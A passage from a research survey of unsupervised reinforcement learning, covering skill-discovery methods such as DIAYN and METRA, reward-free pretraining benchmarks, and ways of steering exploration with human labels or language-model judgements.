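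After training, the discriminator can also be used to pick the skill most likely to have produced a recording of another agent's behaviour. The half-cheetah could imitate standing upright, a flip and a fall onto its face this way, but not a handstand.

### Distinguishable need not mean useful

The weakness of this kind of reward is that skills can earn the maximum by differing only very slightly. For example, 50 skills could each hold one of the ant's knees at a slightly different angle. If the discriminator can read the angle precisely, it identifies every skill with certainty, and the ant earns 3.91 nats per step. Fifty skills that walk in different directions can't earn more than that, however far they go. They may well earn less, because they all start in the same place and the discriminator can't tell them apart until they separate. Walking is also harder to learn, and an ant that stumbles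 becomes harder to recognise.

Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference is enough to make skills distinguishable, and hoped that random actions would push them further apart. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that this was not enough. In their experiments, the ant trained with DIAYN stayed in place and took up various poses. By the end of an episode, the states of both the ant and the half-cheetah had changed less after DIAYN training than under a random policy. When the half-cheetah had to jump hurdles, more skill training made DIAYN's results worse.

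This seems to conflict with the walking ant of 2018. The studies differed in several ways, one being that the posing ant's code consisted of continuous numbers instead of a choice from a list. The different results are not surprising, since an agent can earn the same reward by posing or walking, and details of the training may determine which it finds first.

The 2022 study proposed rewarding distance. A network φ turns each state into a few numbers, and the agent earns a reward for moving through this learned space in the direction given by its code. Training prevents φ from stretching distances, so two states can't be further apart there than they really are, and the agent has to make larger changes to its state to earn more. With a continuous code, the ant now travelled far in almost every direction. With a list of 16 codes, it learned five ways of moving about, six rotations, three poses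 and two flips.

"Distance" here means the difference between two lists of measurements, such as positions and joint angles. It depends on the units, so Park and colleagues rescaled each measurement beforehand. The method also doesn't suit camera images, because the image may hardly change when an ant walks across a uniform floor, while a change in the lighting alters every pixel.

### METRA: distance in steps

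Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced this distance with the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This number doesn't depend on whether the agent observes joint angles or pixels. As before, a network φ turns each state into a few numbers, and the code z is a direction in that space. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

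and the constraint is that states one step apart can be at most 1 apart in the learned space. Suppose the code is (1, 0) and a step takes the agent from (3, 2) to (3.8, 2.6). It has moved a distance of 1, and the reward is 0.8, the part of the movement that lies in the right direction.

The total reward for an episode depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. If an ant can get into a certain pose in five steps, the start and the pose are at most 5 apart in the learned space, so ending the episode in that pose earns the ant at most 5. If it ends at a place that takes at least 150 steps to reach, it can earn up to 150. DIAYN's reward would be the same in both cases if the discriminator recognised both skills.

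The directions in METRA have no preset meaning. The program trains φ to make the same total as large as possible within the constraint, so φ's few numbers come to represent the aspects of the world that take longest to change. For a walking body, they usually represent its position on the floor and mostly leave out the positions of its legs, because these take only a few steps to change.

Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated bodies and scenes. In two of them, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, the agent saw only camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. METRA was the first method without a task reward to learn varied ways of moving around from images in these two, and it covered the most ground in most of the comparisons. Methods that only explore, including the curiosity module and random network distillation, didn't fully explore the floor even when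 the ant could read its own joint angles. These methods seek novelty, and an ant can find endless new combinations of joint angles and speeds while staying in one place.

METRA's skills can also take an agent to a chosen goal without further training. The program computes φ for the current state and for the goal, then uses the direction from the first to the second as the code. Park and colleagues used this method to solve five goal-reaching tasks, and METRA did better than the rival methods on all of them.

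However, the researchers coloured the floors so that an agent could tell its location from the picture. They also judged the walking bodies by how much floor the bodies covered, which is close to what METRA encourages. Distance in the learned space is also the same in both directions, even when a real journey takes more steps one way than the other. If an agent can fall off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to climb back, the constraint allows a distance of at most 1 between the top and the bottom, so the agent gets very little reward from METRA for climbing back.

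### Was distance the reason?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, disputed the explanation but not the results. One of them was Benjamin Eysenbach, who had led the work on DIAYN. They pointed out that METRA's program enforces the constraint only on average, so single steps in the learned space can be longer than 1. They also showed that training φ this way is approximately the same as maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and steps:

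bound = E[(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z] − E[log E_z′ exp((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′)]

The second term averages over other codes z′ and penalises steps that would fit those codes too. It also tends to penalise long steps, because a long step fits some codes very well. METRA trains φ with an approximation of the whole bound but rewards its policy with only the first term. In effect, the policy maximises mutual information plus a bonus for large movements through the learned space.

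Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method on this basis, contrastive successor features. It did about as well as METRA on six tasks, in exploration and in later use. Mutual information is therefore compatible with far-reaching skills, but the agent still needs an extra incentive to move.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) found another fault in the skills. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, they showed that the meaning of a METRA code drifts during training. The program stores old episodes with their codes and keeps learning from them, but a code that once made the agent walk north may later make it walk east. Their fix gives each stored episode a new code that matches its direction in the current learned space.

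They also tested a METRA agent from new starting points after training it from only one. It followed different paths from each, even with the same skill code, because its policy had come to depend on its absolute position. This is a serious fault in a skill meant for reuse. Their repair was to hide the information that φ already captures, which is mostly about location, from the policy. With both repairs, the method learned meaningful skills for a simulated dog and a simulated fish, where the other methods failed.

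On a flat floor, walking north and walking east are the same behaviour in different directions, but METRA-style methods have to learn them separately. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with rotation built in, which covered more ground and learned later tasks faster. This works because the designers already know that direction makes no difference to how the body moves.

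### What a set of skills can and can't cover

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proved that even a perfect learning algorithm would miss some useful behaviours if it only maximised mutual information. The proof represents each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier steps counting for more if there is discounting.

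Consider a building with three rooms, A, B and C, and an agent with three buttons. Each button sends it to a random room, wherever it is now:

| Button | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 35% | 35% | 30% |

In the long run, an agent that always presses button 1 spends 80 per cent of its time in room A. By mixing buttons, it can divide its time among the rooms in any way that falls between the results of pressing a single button. In the picture below, each corner of the large triangle represents spending all the time in one room, and the small triangle contains every division of time the agent can achieve.

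```
                    C
                  /   \
                /       \
              /           \
            /               \
          /                   \
        /                       \
      /             3             \
    /        .             .        \
  /   1.............x.............2   \
A---------------------------------------B
```

If a reward depends only on the room, some corner of the small triangle is always a best policy. The agent should press button 1 if room A gives the most reward, button 2 if room B does, and button 3 if only room C gives any reward. A complete set of skills would therefore include all three corners.

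Maximising mutual information selects only buttons 1 and 2, each half the time. Averaging their policies gives the point x, with 45 per cent of the time in room A, 45 per cent in room B and 10 per cent in room C. Policies 1 and 2 each differ from x by 0.31 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Policy 3 differs from x by only 0.15 nats, so including it would lower the mutual information. If a person later rewards the agent for being in room C, its best skill spends 10 per cent of the time there, although 30 per cent was possible.

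Every learned skill is the best policy for some reward, but the set doesn't include a best policy for every reward. Under a mild technical condition, there can be no more distinct skills than states, while there can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With three actions and ten states, there can be 59,049 corners but at most 10 distinct skills, and adding more codes only produces duplicates.

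The same paper has a more encouraging result about x, the average of the skills. Suppose an adversary chooses the reward, and the agent then has to adapt. The agent's loss is the reward it still misses after adapting, plus the divergence between its new distribution of time and its starting one. x is the starting point with the smallest worst-case loss. In the example, x is at most 0.31 nats from any distribution the agent can achieve, and moving it closer to policy 1 would take it further from policy 2. An agent can start from x by picking one of its skills at random.

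The theorem assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution of time directly and exactly. A real agent adjusts the weights of a neural network and must learn by trial how those adjustments change where it goes. The theorem also covers the worst possible reward, and people rarely choose tasks that way. The paper describes this form of adaptation as somewhat unrealistic, but says that no earlier proof was known that such skills were optimal in any sense.

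### Twenty rewards and nine flies

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, October 2026) compared 20 intrinsic rewards with the behaviour and brain activity of fruit flies. The animal data came from nine flies that walked on a floating ball in the dark with their heads held still. In an earlier analysis of these flies, activity in one small brain region had weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

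Kutscher and colleagues trained a simulated fly with each reward. Every tenth of a second, the fly chose one of seven ready-made movements: walk forward, turn left or right, turn hard left or right, stop, or groom. After 50 million choices, they froze the policy, put the fly on a simulated ball, and tried to predict its turns from its network's activity.

Nine of the 20 rewards produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. DIAYN gave the best overall match. The prediction accuracy, where 50 per cent is chance, was:

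| | From brain or network activity | From earlier movement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up, a curiosity method | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN's turns were much easier to predict than a real fly's, so Never Give Up was closer to the flies on accuracy alone. Kutscher and colleagues gave more weight to the ratio between the two columns, which is about 1.10 for both the flies and DIAYN. This ratio shows that internal activity carries information about future turns that past movement doesn't.

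DIAYN also reproduced differences between individual flies, some of which mostly turn left and others mostly right. Nine DIAYN skills, each held for half an hour, covered more of this range than the other methods did. An untrained DIAYN network and contrastive successor features followed the same schedule and varied far less, so holding one skill for that long does not explain the result by itself. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may keep to one strategy while the population explores more widely, but they have not tested this on flies.

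The result is consistent with the evidence that DIAYN tends to learn poses rather than walking. The researchers had supplied the simulated fly's movements, so it didn't have to discover walking and couldn't choose slightly different joint angles. Recognisable skills could then differ in where and how often the fly turned. The comparison covers only one kind of behaviour in nine animals, and a different reward may suit another species, as novelty did in the earlier work on zebrafish.

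## 2021 to 2026: whether reward-free practice helps once a task is given

Researchers judged most earlier agents by what they did without a task. By 2021, many were testing a more modest claim, that practice without a task reward prepares an agent to learn a task specified afterwards. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) calls this approach unsupervised reinforcement learning, and its agent has to solve the later tasks in far fewer steps than it spent practising.

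Engineers often adjust a reward function many times before an agent does what they want, and each change normally means collecting new data. Exploring before the task is specified could avoid this. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* proved that a single exploration phase can serve any number of reward functions, though it may take more episodes. The number of episodes an agent needs grows in proportion to the number of states when the reward is known in advance, and with the square of that number when it is not. In the worst case, an environment with 100 states therefore takes roughly 100 times as many episodes to explore without a known reward. The guarantee covers every possible reward function, including many that nobody would choose, so practice for ordinary tasks might take far fewer episodes.

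### A shared test

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, set up a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. Earlier studies had used different learning algorithms, tasks and ways of scoring, which made their results hard to compare. The benchmark has two phases:

1. The agent practises for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward.
2. For each task, a copy of the agent receives the task reward and practises for another 100,000 steps, starting from the networks it has already trained.

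The score is a percentage of what an agent achieves after training on that task alone for 2 million steps. Laskin and colleagues would consider the benchmark solved if agents scored close to 100 per cent.

Three simulated bodies have four tasks each. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip. A four-legged body has to stand, walk, run and jump, and a robot arm has to reach four targets. The agent observes either measurements of the body, such as joint angles, or camera images.

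Laskin and colleagues tested eight intrinsic rewards with the same underlying learning algorithm:

| Family | Methods | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Curiosity module, RND, Disagreement | Prediction errors or, for Disagreement, differences between several models' predictions |
| Entropy | APT, ProtoRL | States far from the most similar ones in a sample of past experience |
| Competence | DIAYN, SMM, APS | States that reveal which skill the agent is following; SMM and APS also reward varied states |

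None of them solved it. The best reached 40 to 70 per cent, and when agents observed body measurements, starting from scratch was competitive with most of the methods. On the four-legged walking task, the results depended heavily on the choice of reward during practice. An agent with no earlier practice scored 229 after 100,000 steps on the task. Agents that first practised for 2 million steps scored 826 with RND but only 143 with the curiosity module, which was worse than no practice.

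Longer practice often didn't help either. Laskin and colleagues plotted 18 curves, one for each combination of family, body and observation type. In nine of them, the later task score stayed level or fell as reward-free practice went on. The researchers thought this might be the methods' biggest drawback, since the main appeal of reward-free practice is that an agent can do a lot of it.

The curiosity and entropy families did about equally well, and the competence family did worst. For example, when the arm had to reach the top left target, an agent without practice scored 116, the five curiosity and entropy methods scored between 111 and 124, and the three competence methods scored 11, 50 and 65. But one competence method, APS, had the highest average score on all four tasks for the four-legged body after only 100,000 steps of practice with body measurements.

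Laskin and colleagues suspected that the competence methods had too few skills to work with. In the simulators often used before, an episode ends when the body falls over, so the agent learns to stay upright and a small set of skills can cover what remains. Episodes in the new benchmark have a fixed length, so an agent can spend all of its time on the floor, where different ways of lying down are easy to tell apart. Burda and colleagues had found the same end-of-episode problem in video games, and it casts some doubt on earlier successes. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, note that other researchers dispute whether DIAYN and APS were really unsupervised in those simulators, because results drop sharply without the end-of-episode signal.

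Task rewards probably had a small influence on the benchmark's reward-free phase, even though no agent saw them there. Laskin and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and kept the ones that performed best, presumably judging by task scores.

### Near-optimal scores from camera images

The image version was the harder one, and a year later Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, nearly solved it. Their agent had a world model, which the original eight did not, and averaged 93.6 per cent. They also reported results for simpler agents, which makes it possible to see where the improvement came from:

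| Agent | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No world model, no earlier practice | 17.7 |
| World model, no earlier practice | 28.2 |
| No world model, practice with Disagreement | 39.0 |
| World model, practice with a version of Disagreement | 76.6 |
| The same, keeping only the useful parts after practice | 83.1 |
| The same, with planning added | 88.9 |
| The same, with a different intrinsic reward | 93.6 |

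Reward-free practice added about 21 points without a world model and about 48 with one, though the comparison is approximate because the two kinds of agent have different reference scores. Changing the intrinsic reward at the end added fewer than 5 points.

A world model still applies when the reward changes because it has learned what the agent's actions do. The other parts of the agent are tied to the reward they trained on. Its critic, the network that predicts future reward, has learned to predict surprise, which is a poor measure of how well the agent is walking. Rajeswar and colleagues found that keeping the old critic always made performance worse, so they discarded it and trained a new one.

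Keeping the old policy helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The walking bodies receive some reward for almost any movement in the right direction, so a policy that already moved about was a useful start. The arm is rewarded only near its target. The old policy, trained to explore, tended to carry it far from where it started and usually away from the target, so a new policy with random weights found the reward sooner. When Rajeswar and colleagues shrank the rewarded area, the old policy became a greater handicap.

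The planner uses only the task reward. Before each action, the agent simulates several hundred sequences of five actions, estimates the reward each would bring, and generates new sequences close to the best 64. It repeats this 12 times.

The "near-optimal" result is an average across tasks. The agent reached 71 per cent of the reference score when the four-legged body had to run, and 121 per cent when the walker had to flip. Practising first saves more training steps when more tasks share the same practice. For a single task, the agent needs 2.1 million steps, slightly more than the reference agent's 2 million. For all four tasks with one body, it needs 2.4 million, while training four separate agents takes 8 million. The real saving is probably smaller, because the separate agents may have reached good scores well before their training ended, but this is still the clearest practical case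 for practising first.

It is also a favourable case, because the environment hardly changes between practice and task. Rajeswar and colleagues say this makes things easier for a world model. They therefore tried a harder test, in which the agent practised with a normal body and then had to walk with altered limb lengths, delays and noisy actions. With mild or moderate changes, the four-legged agent did better than one trained from scratch in the altered environment for ten times as many steps. With severe changes, it still beat an agent with only 100,000 steps of training, but practice with an intrinsic reward no longer had as clear an advantage over practice with random actions.

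### Twenty-four rewards in one framework

If most of the benefit comes from the world model, an intrinsic reward matters mainly through the experience it collects for that model. Keller and colleagues designed their comparison around this idea. They put nine curiosity rewards, four entropy rewards and eleven competence rewards into the same learning system, DreamerV3, and kept exploring and doing the task strictly apart:

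1. An exploring policy chooses the agent's actions and maximises one of the 24 intrinsic rewards.
2. The program stores the resulting experience and trains a world model on it.
3. A separate network learns to predict the task reward from the same experience.
4. A task policy practises in imagination, meaning on sequences that the world model generates, and tries to maximise the predicted task reward.

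Steps 3 and 4 can't change the world model or the exploring policy. Keller and colleagues then test the task policy in the real environment. They call this "zero-shot" because nobody has yet collected experience by attempting the task. However, the task policy has trained on the task reward all along, though not in the real environment.

On 25 simulated control tasks with body sensors, a million steps of exploration were enough for many of the methods to match an agent trained on the task reward. Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, was much harder. The agent saw only images, and after 5 million steps of exploration the best method reached 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's score. Many of the entropy and competence rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks did no better than it in Craftax. A plain reward for prediction error was among the strongest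 methods there.

Keller and colleagues point to the structure of the game to explain the difference. A player who wants a stone pickaxe must first gather the right materials and make other tools, so the model has to keep track of events over a long time. Images alone don't explain the difference, because the curiosity and entropy methods also did well when a simulated walker had to learn from a camera. Keller and colleagues also suspect that competence rewards work less well because mutual information is hard to estimate from images.

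The competence methods were also at a disadvantage because the task policies in this comparison were not given the learned skills. Keller and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the collected experience. The comparison therefore shows that skill discovery is a poor way to gather data for a game like Craftax, but it did not test whether the skills themselves would have been useful.

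In their overall ranking, curiosity methods come first with a score of 83, where 100 means the best rank in every setting. Entropy methods score 65 and competence methods 53. Each score is based on the four best methods in the family. There were only four entropy methods, so even the weakest counted, while the five weakest of the nine curiosity methods were left out. This may explain some of curiosity's lead over entropy, but it can't explain why competence came last, since its best four were chosen from eleven.

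Results also varied within each family of methods. One comparison measured the average gain over starting from scratch across nine adaptation settings, as a percentage of the task-trained score. The entropy method ProtoRL gained 25.8 per cent, slightly more than the best curiosity method shown, which gained 23.8 per cent. An adapted version of APT, a close relative of ProtoRL, lost 1.7 per cent. More complex methods often did no better than simpler ones. For example, plain prediction error gained 17.7 per cent, while the more elaborate curiosity module gained 12.8 per cent.

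### Transfer to other tasks

A world model that helps with one task might be useless for another. Keller and colleagues tested this with the walker by collecting all the experience in its standing environment and then training task policies to stand, walk and run. Their baseline used experience from an agent that had been learning to stand. Such an agent spends much of its time upright and still, so a world model trained on its experience should predict running less accurately. Curiosity gave the largest gains over this baseline. With camera images, the competence methods did much worse than the other two families.

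The coverage can be patchy, as it was in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm could move objects and operate switches. After a million steps, the agent that had explored with RND succeeded every time at the microwave task. None of the 24 methods succeeded with the hinged cabinet, and only ProtoRL ever succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20 per cent of attempts. An intrinsic reward that prepares an agent for one task evidently may not prepare it for another, and this becomes clear only after the agent has practised.

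The few-shot tests allowed the agent some real practice with the task reward. The researchers kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the task policy and the reward predictor. They trained the new ones on the stored experience for 5,000 updates before the agent began to practise the task. Once practice began, the task reward could also change the world model. The large reduction in Craftax task practice reported earlier comes from these tests.

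The agent that achieved it used Never Give Up, which multiplies two kinds of novelty. One compares the current situation with others in the recent sequence, and the other, RND, fades over the course of training. A familiar place can therefore still earn some reward if the agent hasn't been there lately. Keller and colleagues think this extra memory of recent situations suits a game in which one achievement builds on another, but they haven't tested that explanation separately.

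### When more imagined practice does harm

Practice in imagination can be extended without collecting new experience. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates of the task policy before any real practice, using the seven best intrinsic rewards. For the walker with a camera, more updates led to better performance both at the start and after the policy had practised the real task.

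In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the policy's first attempts but made it worse at learning from real practice afterwards. With 500,000 updates, the first attempts were no better than before and the later learning was much worse.

This probably happens because the world model has learned only part of the game. It may predict familiar situations accurately but be wrong about the steps that lead further. A policy that practises in such a model for a long time settles on what works there and is then slow to try anything else. The comparison is imperfect, because the policies with 500,000 updates had trained alongside the world model during exploration, while the others started fresh on a finished one. Still, this harm came from practice on the task reward. The reward-free experience was the same in each case, and its usefulness depended on how the agent used it.

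### Where the task reward enters

"Zero-shot" has other meanings in this literature. For Touati and colleagues, it means that an agent can produce a good policy for a new reward function at once, without further training or planning. Their approach starts from a forecast of where a policy will take the agent. Suppose that an agent following a certain policy will spend 6 steps in the kitchen, 3 in the hall and 1 on the stairs, with later steps counting for less. If somebody then sets a reward of 1 for each step in the kitchen and −2 for each step on the stairs, the policy is worth 6 − 2 = 4. In general,

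value = M × r

where M is the forecast and r is the list of rewards. M doesn't depend on r, so the agent can learn it in advance. It can't store a separate forecast for every policy in a large environment, so the best method in the study compresses them into short lists of numbers, and uses the rewards of some example states to work out which policy to follow.

Touati and colleagues tested this on experience that other agents had collected with intrinsic rewards. They specified most tasks by giving the method the rewards for 10,000 states. On experience collected with RND, the method scored 85 per cent as high as an agent trained on the same experience with the task reward. All the environments were small and had no randomness.

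*InDRiVE* (2025), a study of simulated driving, uses the term in another way. After reward-free practice, the researchers froze the exploring policy and tested it in a town where it had not trained. They used driving measures only to evaluate this policy, and added a task reward only in a second stage.

| Test | What the task reward does before the agent is graded |
|---|---|
| Laskin and colleagues; Rajeswar and colleagues | Trains the agent for 100,000 steps after reward-free practice |
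| Keller and colleagues, zero-shot | Trains a reward predictor and a task policy on the explorer's experience |
| Keller and colleagues, few-shot | Trains a new task policy on old experience, then the whole task-solving agent during real practice |
| Touati and colleagues | Selects a policy from those the agent has already learned |
| *InDRiVE*, zero-shot | Nothing |
| *InDRiVE*, fine-tuning | Trains a task policy during a short period of practice |

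Some training described as reward-free still uses rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates methods that use no reward signals from ones that train on many randomly chosen reward functions, in the hope that the later task's reward function will resemble some of them. It calls the second kind "pseudo reward-free".

Several of these tests also require calculating the task reward for experience the agent collected earlier, which is easy in a simulator. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, object that in many problems the agent learns what counts as success only when it succeeds. Their method trains a policy to spread its time widely over the environment, so that it has a good chance of finding the reward later. It gave agents a better start than standard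 methods, but so far only in simple navigation tasks.

The experiments support the idea that much of the learning can happen before anyone has chosen a task, and that one period of practice can then serve several tasks. In nearly all of them, people still had to state a goal later. An agent that practised without a reward then learned to walk in 100,000 steps, but only because somebody rewarded it for walking. Even the driver with no task reward was useful only to the extent that it scored well on measures people had chosen.

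It is less clear how late the task can arrive. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that the evidence comes mostly from studies of exploration by itself, or from tests with a separate practice phase before the task. These experiments don't cover an agent working in the world for years, which would have to keep exploring while people gave it new tasks and changed old ones.

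Laskin and colleagues warned that an agent practising without a task reward may develop behaviour that people don't want, and that a capable robot could damage itself or its surroundings while it explores. They suggested limiting exploration to what people find acceptable. Somebody would then have to define what is acceptable before the practice begins, even if the task comes later.

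## 2022 to 2026: human judgement returns as a guide to what is worth learning

In a simulated kitchen, an agent can put the fork to the left of the knife, then to the right of it, then slightly further away. Each arrangement is new, learnable and easy to tell from the others. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used rearranging silverware as an example of a task that could occupy an agent indefinitely. A reward for learning progress keeps an agent away from unlearnable noise such as static, but not from endless trivial variations like these.

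Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, trained a simulated cheetah from camera images with METRA, which rewards skills for taking the agent many steps from where it started. The cheetah travelled far in both directions but flipped over in more than 70 per cent of episodes, which could damage a real robot.

Researchers have responded by putting people's judgement back into the training. They usually keep the intrinsic reward and add something that steers it.

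### A language model decides what is boring

Lehman and Stanley, who had introduced novelty search, helped write *OMNI*. The paper argues that hand-written formulas for interestingness go wrong once an agent optimises them. It proposes asking a language model instead, because the model learns from human writing, and people write a great deal about what interests and bores them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, with the survival part of the game removed. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. The agent received an extrinsic reward for completing whichever task it was given, so this was not reward-free training. The question was how to choose the tasks:

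1. The program estimates how fast the agent's success rate on each task is changing, and favours tasks where it is changing quickly.
2. GPT-3 reads a list of tasks the agent already does well and picks out which other tasks are interesting.
3. The program multiplies the chance of choosing each boring task by 0.001.

They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time:

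| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3 | 82 | 14 |

The agent guided by GPT-3 also learned more of the boring tasks, probably because an agent that can gather wood needs little extra practice to gather more of it. But Zhang and colleagues had decided which tasks were boring, and their prompt gave GPT-3 examples of how to choose, so the experiment shows that the model could apply a distinction people had already drawn.

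In a second experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 generated the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. This agent learned 13 tasks, while an agent guided by learning progress alone learned 2. That comparison is less informative, because the second agent's tasks were random combinations of conditions and most were too difficult, so GPT-4 may have helped mainly by suggesting easier tasks.

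*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether a model's taste matches people's in a field where nobody has written down the answer, which neither earlier experiment did. It used a large library of computer-checked mathematical proofs whose contributors list the main results of each file. A language model rated theorems from their statements alone. In pairs where only one theorem was a listed result, the model rated that one higher about 76 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A simple formula using features such as the length of the statement and the proof reached 78 per cent, and the two combined reached 81. The model dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But a formula that ignores what the theorems mean did about as well, which is a reason to check such models before an agent spends months relying on their ratings.

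Zhang and colleagues also expected any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system was trained to satisfy it. They suggested correcting the model with new human feedback.

### From comparisons to labels

Some researchers ask people directly. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) showed a labeller pairs of recorded behaviours, asked which was better, and trained a model to predict these preferences. It then restricted skill discovery to the regions that the model rated as desirable. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), by the same researchers, added the predicted preference to the skill reward, with an adjustable weight. A higher weight generally made the skills closer to what people wanted but less varied.

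Comparisons work poorly when people want several different things. If a football coach needs both runners and kickers, asking whether a clip of running is better than a clip of kicking reveals little. The coach could compare clips for one skill at a time, but with 16 skills, a random pair of clips will seldom show the one in question. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) proved that the chance that a comparison is informative falls in proportion to the number of categories, while the chance that a label is informative does not fall.

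In their new method, a person watches one clip and either names the behaviour or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict the labels, and the agent's reward becomes

r = exploration + diversity + w × relevance

where w starts at 0 and grows as labels arrive. The program also divides the skill codes equally among the categories. This prevents the agent from filling its whole repertoire with the easiest one, such as fifty ways of running forward. In a simulated circular room, the agent had to learn to reach between 2 and 16 target sectors. Skills learned from comparisons began to miss sectors when there were four, while skills learned from labels covered them much more evenly.

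The method also did better than unguided ones on simulated walking bodies, but its guidance contained a good deal of information about the test. A program, rather than a person, supplied up to 1,400 labels, and it calculated them from the rewards for the tasks that the researchers later used as tests. With only 40 labels, the method still beat an unguided rival when neither had practised the task.

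The one trial with real people used the circular room with four sectors, and the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills closely matched those from simulated labels. Clips of a robot's gait would take longer to judge than these still images of paths across a room.

### Forty labels and a map

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the labels to good, neutral and bad, and spread each one to similar states. It measured similarity by distance in METRA's learned space, where states a few steps apart are close together. A fallen robot may have nearly the same coordinates as one standing in the same spot, but the two can be far apart in this space if getting up takes many steps.

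For each state, the program finds the distance to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, written d₀, d₁ and d₂, and calculates a weight:

w = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

The agent's reward is METRA's usual reward multiplied by a weight, w. If a state coincides with a good example and is 2 units from a neutral one and 3 from a bad one, its weight is 1.80. If the good and bad examples swap places, the weight is 0.20, so the same movement earns a ninth as much reward. The labels lower the reward in some places without specifying what the agent should do elsewhere.

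In one test, a simulated ant had to avoid the southern half of a plane. The score was the number of safe squares visited minus the number of unsafe ones. METRA alone scored −1,426. With 40 labelled clips of 20 steps each, COLLIE scored 1,333, close to the 1,381 scored by a version that used a hand-written rule. A program again supplied the labels, this time by applying rules people had written.

### Twenty recorded motions

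Labels can only steer an agent that sometimes does something worth labelling. An agent with many joints may never do so, because it can move in far more uncoordinated ways than coordinated ones. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated humanoid with 69 joint controls. Neither DIAYN, which rewards recognisable skills, nor METRA learned anything that looked meaningful. METRA's humanoid moved its arms, legs, torso and head independently and apparently at random.

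Rho and colleagues supplied 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Their method works as follows:

1. Before the humanoid moves at all, a network learns to turn each body state into a direction on a sphere. States from the same recording should point the same way, and states from different recordings should point in different directions.
2. In some episodes, the skill code is the direction of one recording. The agent earns more the closer its own states come to that direction, which trains it to imitate the recording.
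3. In the other episodes, the code is a random direction. The agent earns the same kind of reward, but now has to find movements that fit between the recorded ones.

The agent starts each episode in a pose from a recording. This makes it unlikely to develop a separate repertoire of convulsions.

The researchers measured how far the humanoid's movements were from real ones, so lower scores are better. For running, their method scored 9.4, compared with 132 for DIAYN and 140 for METRA. The recordings included only one sidestep, to the right, but the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by various amounts, which let it travel in many directions. When it was later asked to reach a target while moving backwards, it took a long detour to avoid facing the way it was going.

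The recordings also limit what the agent can discover. It finds variations on what people showed it. Rho and colleagues leave combinations, such as walking while punching, to future work.

### Learning skills by trying to win

A game can guide an agent without anyone demonstrating or labelling particular skills. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots compete at sumo, fencing, air hockey or boxing against earlier versions of themselves. One policy sees the whole game, chooses one of five or six skills every ten steps, and earns only the game reward. A second policy turns the chosen skill into joint movements. It earns the game reward plus a small bonus if a discriminator can recognise the skill from the robot's own body.

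A robot could still earn the bonus by holding its knees at slightly different angles, but it would lose the match. The second policy can't see the opponent, which helps keep each skill's behaviour roughly the same throughout a game. After training, a person can take over from the first policy and select skills with a keyboard.

The humanoid boxer learned to walk, punch and raise its arms in a guard. To measure the variety of skills, the researchers had a language model describe a video of each one, then calculated how different the descriptions were. Skills with no recognisable meaning added nothing to the score. The game-trained skills scored about twice as high as the best competing method for the ant and the humanoid, and 28 per cent higher for the robot arm. Five people, including two of the researchers, then used the skills to steer robots through mazes and push a cube. They succeeded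 in at least 84 per cent of attempts at each task, although the robots had never trained on these tasks.

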